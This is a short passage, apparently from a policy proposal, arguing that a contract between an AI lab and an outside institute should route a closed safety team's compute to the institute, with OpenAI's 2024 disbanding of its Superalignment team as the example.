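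The lab might close one of the named teams before the contract ends, so the contract should say what happens to that team's compute. It could pass to the institute. Under such a clause, when OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024, the team's compute would have gone to outside researchers instead of back into the company's budget.
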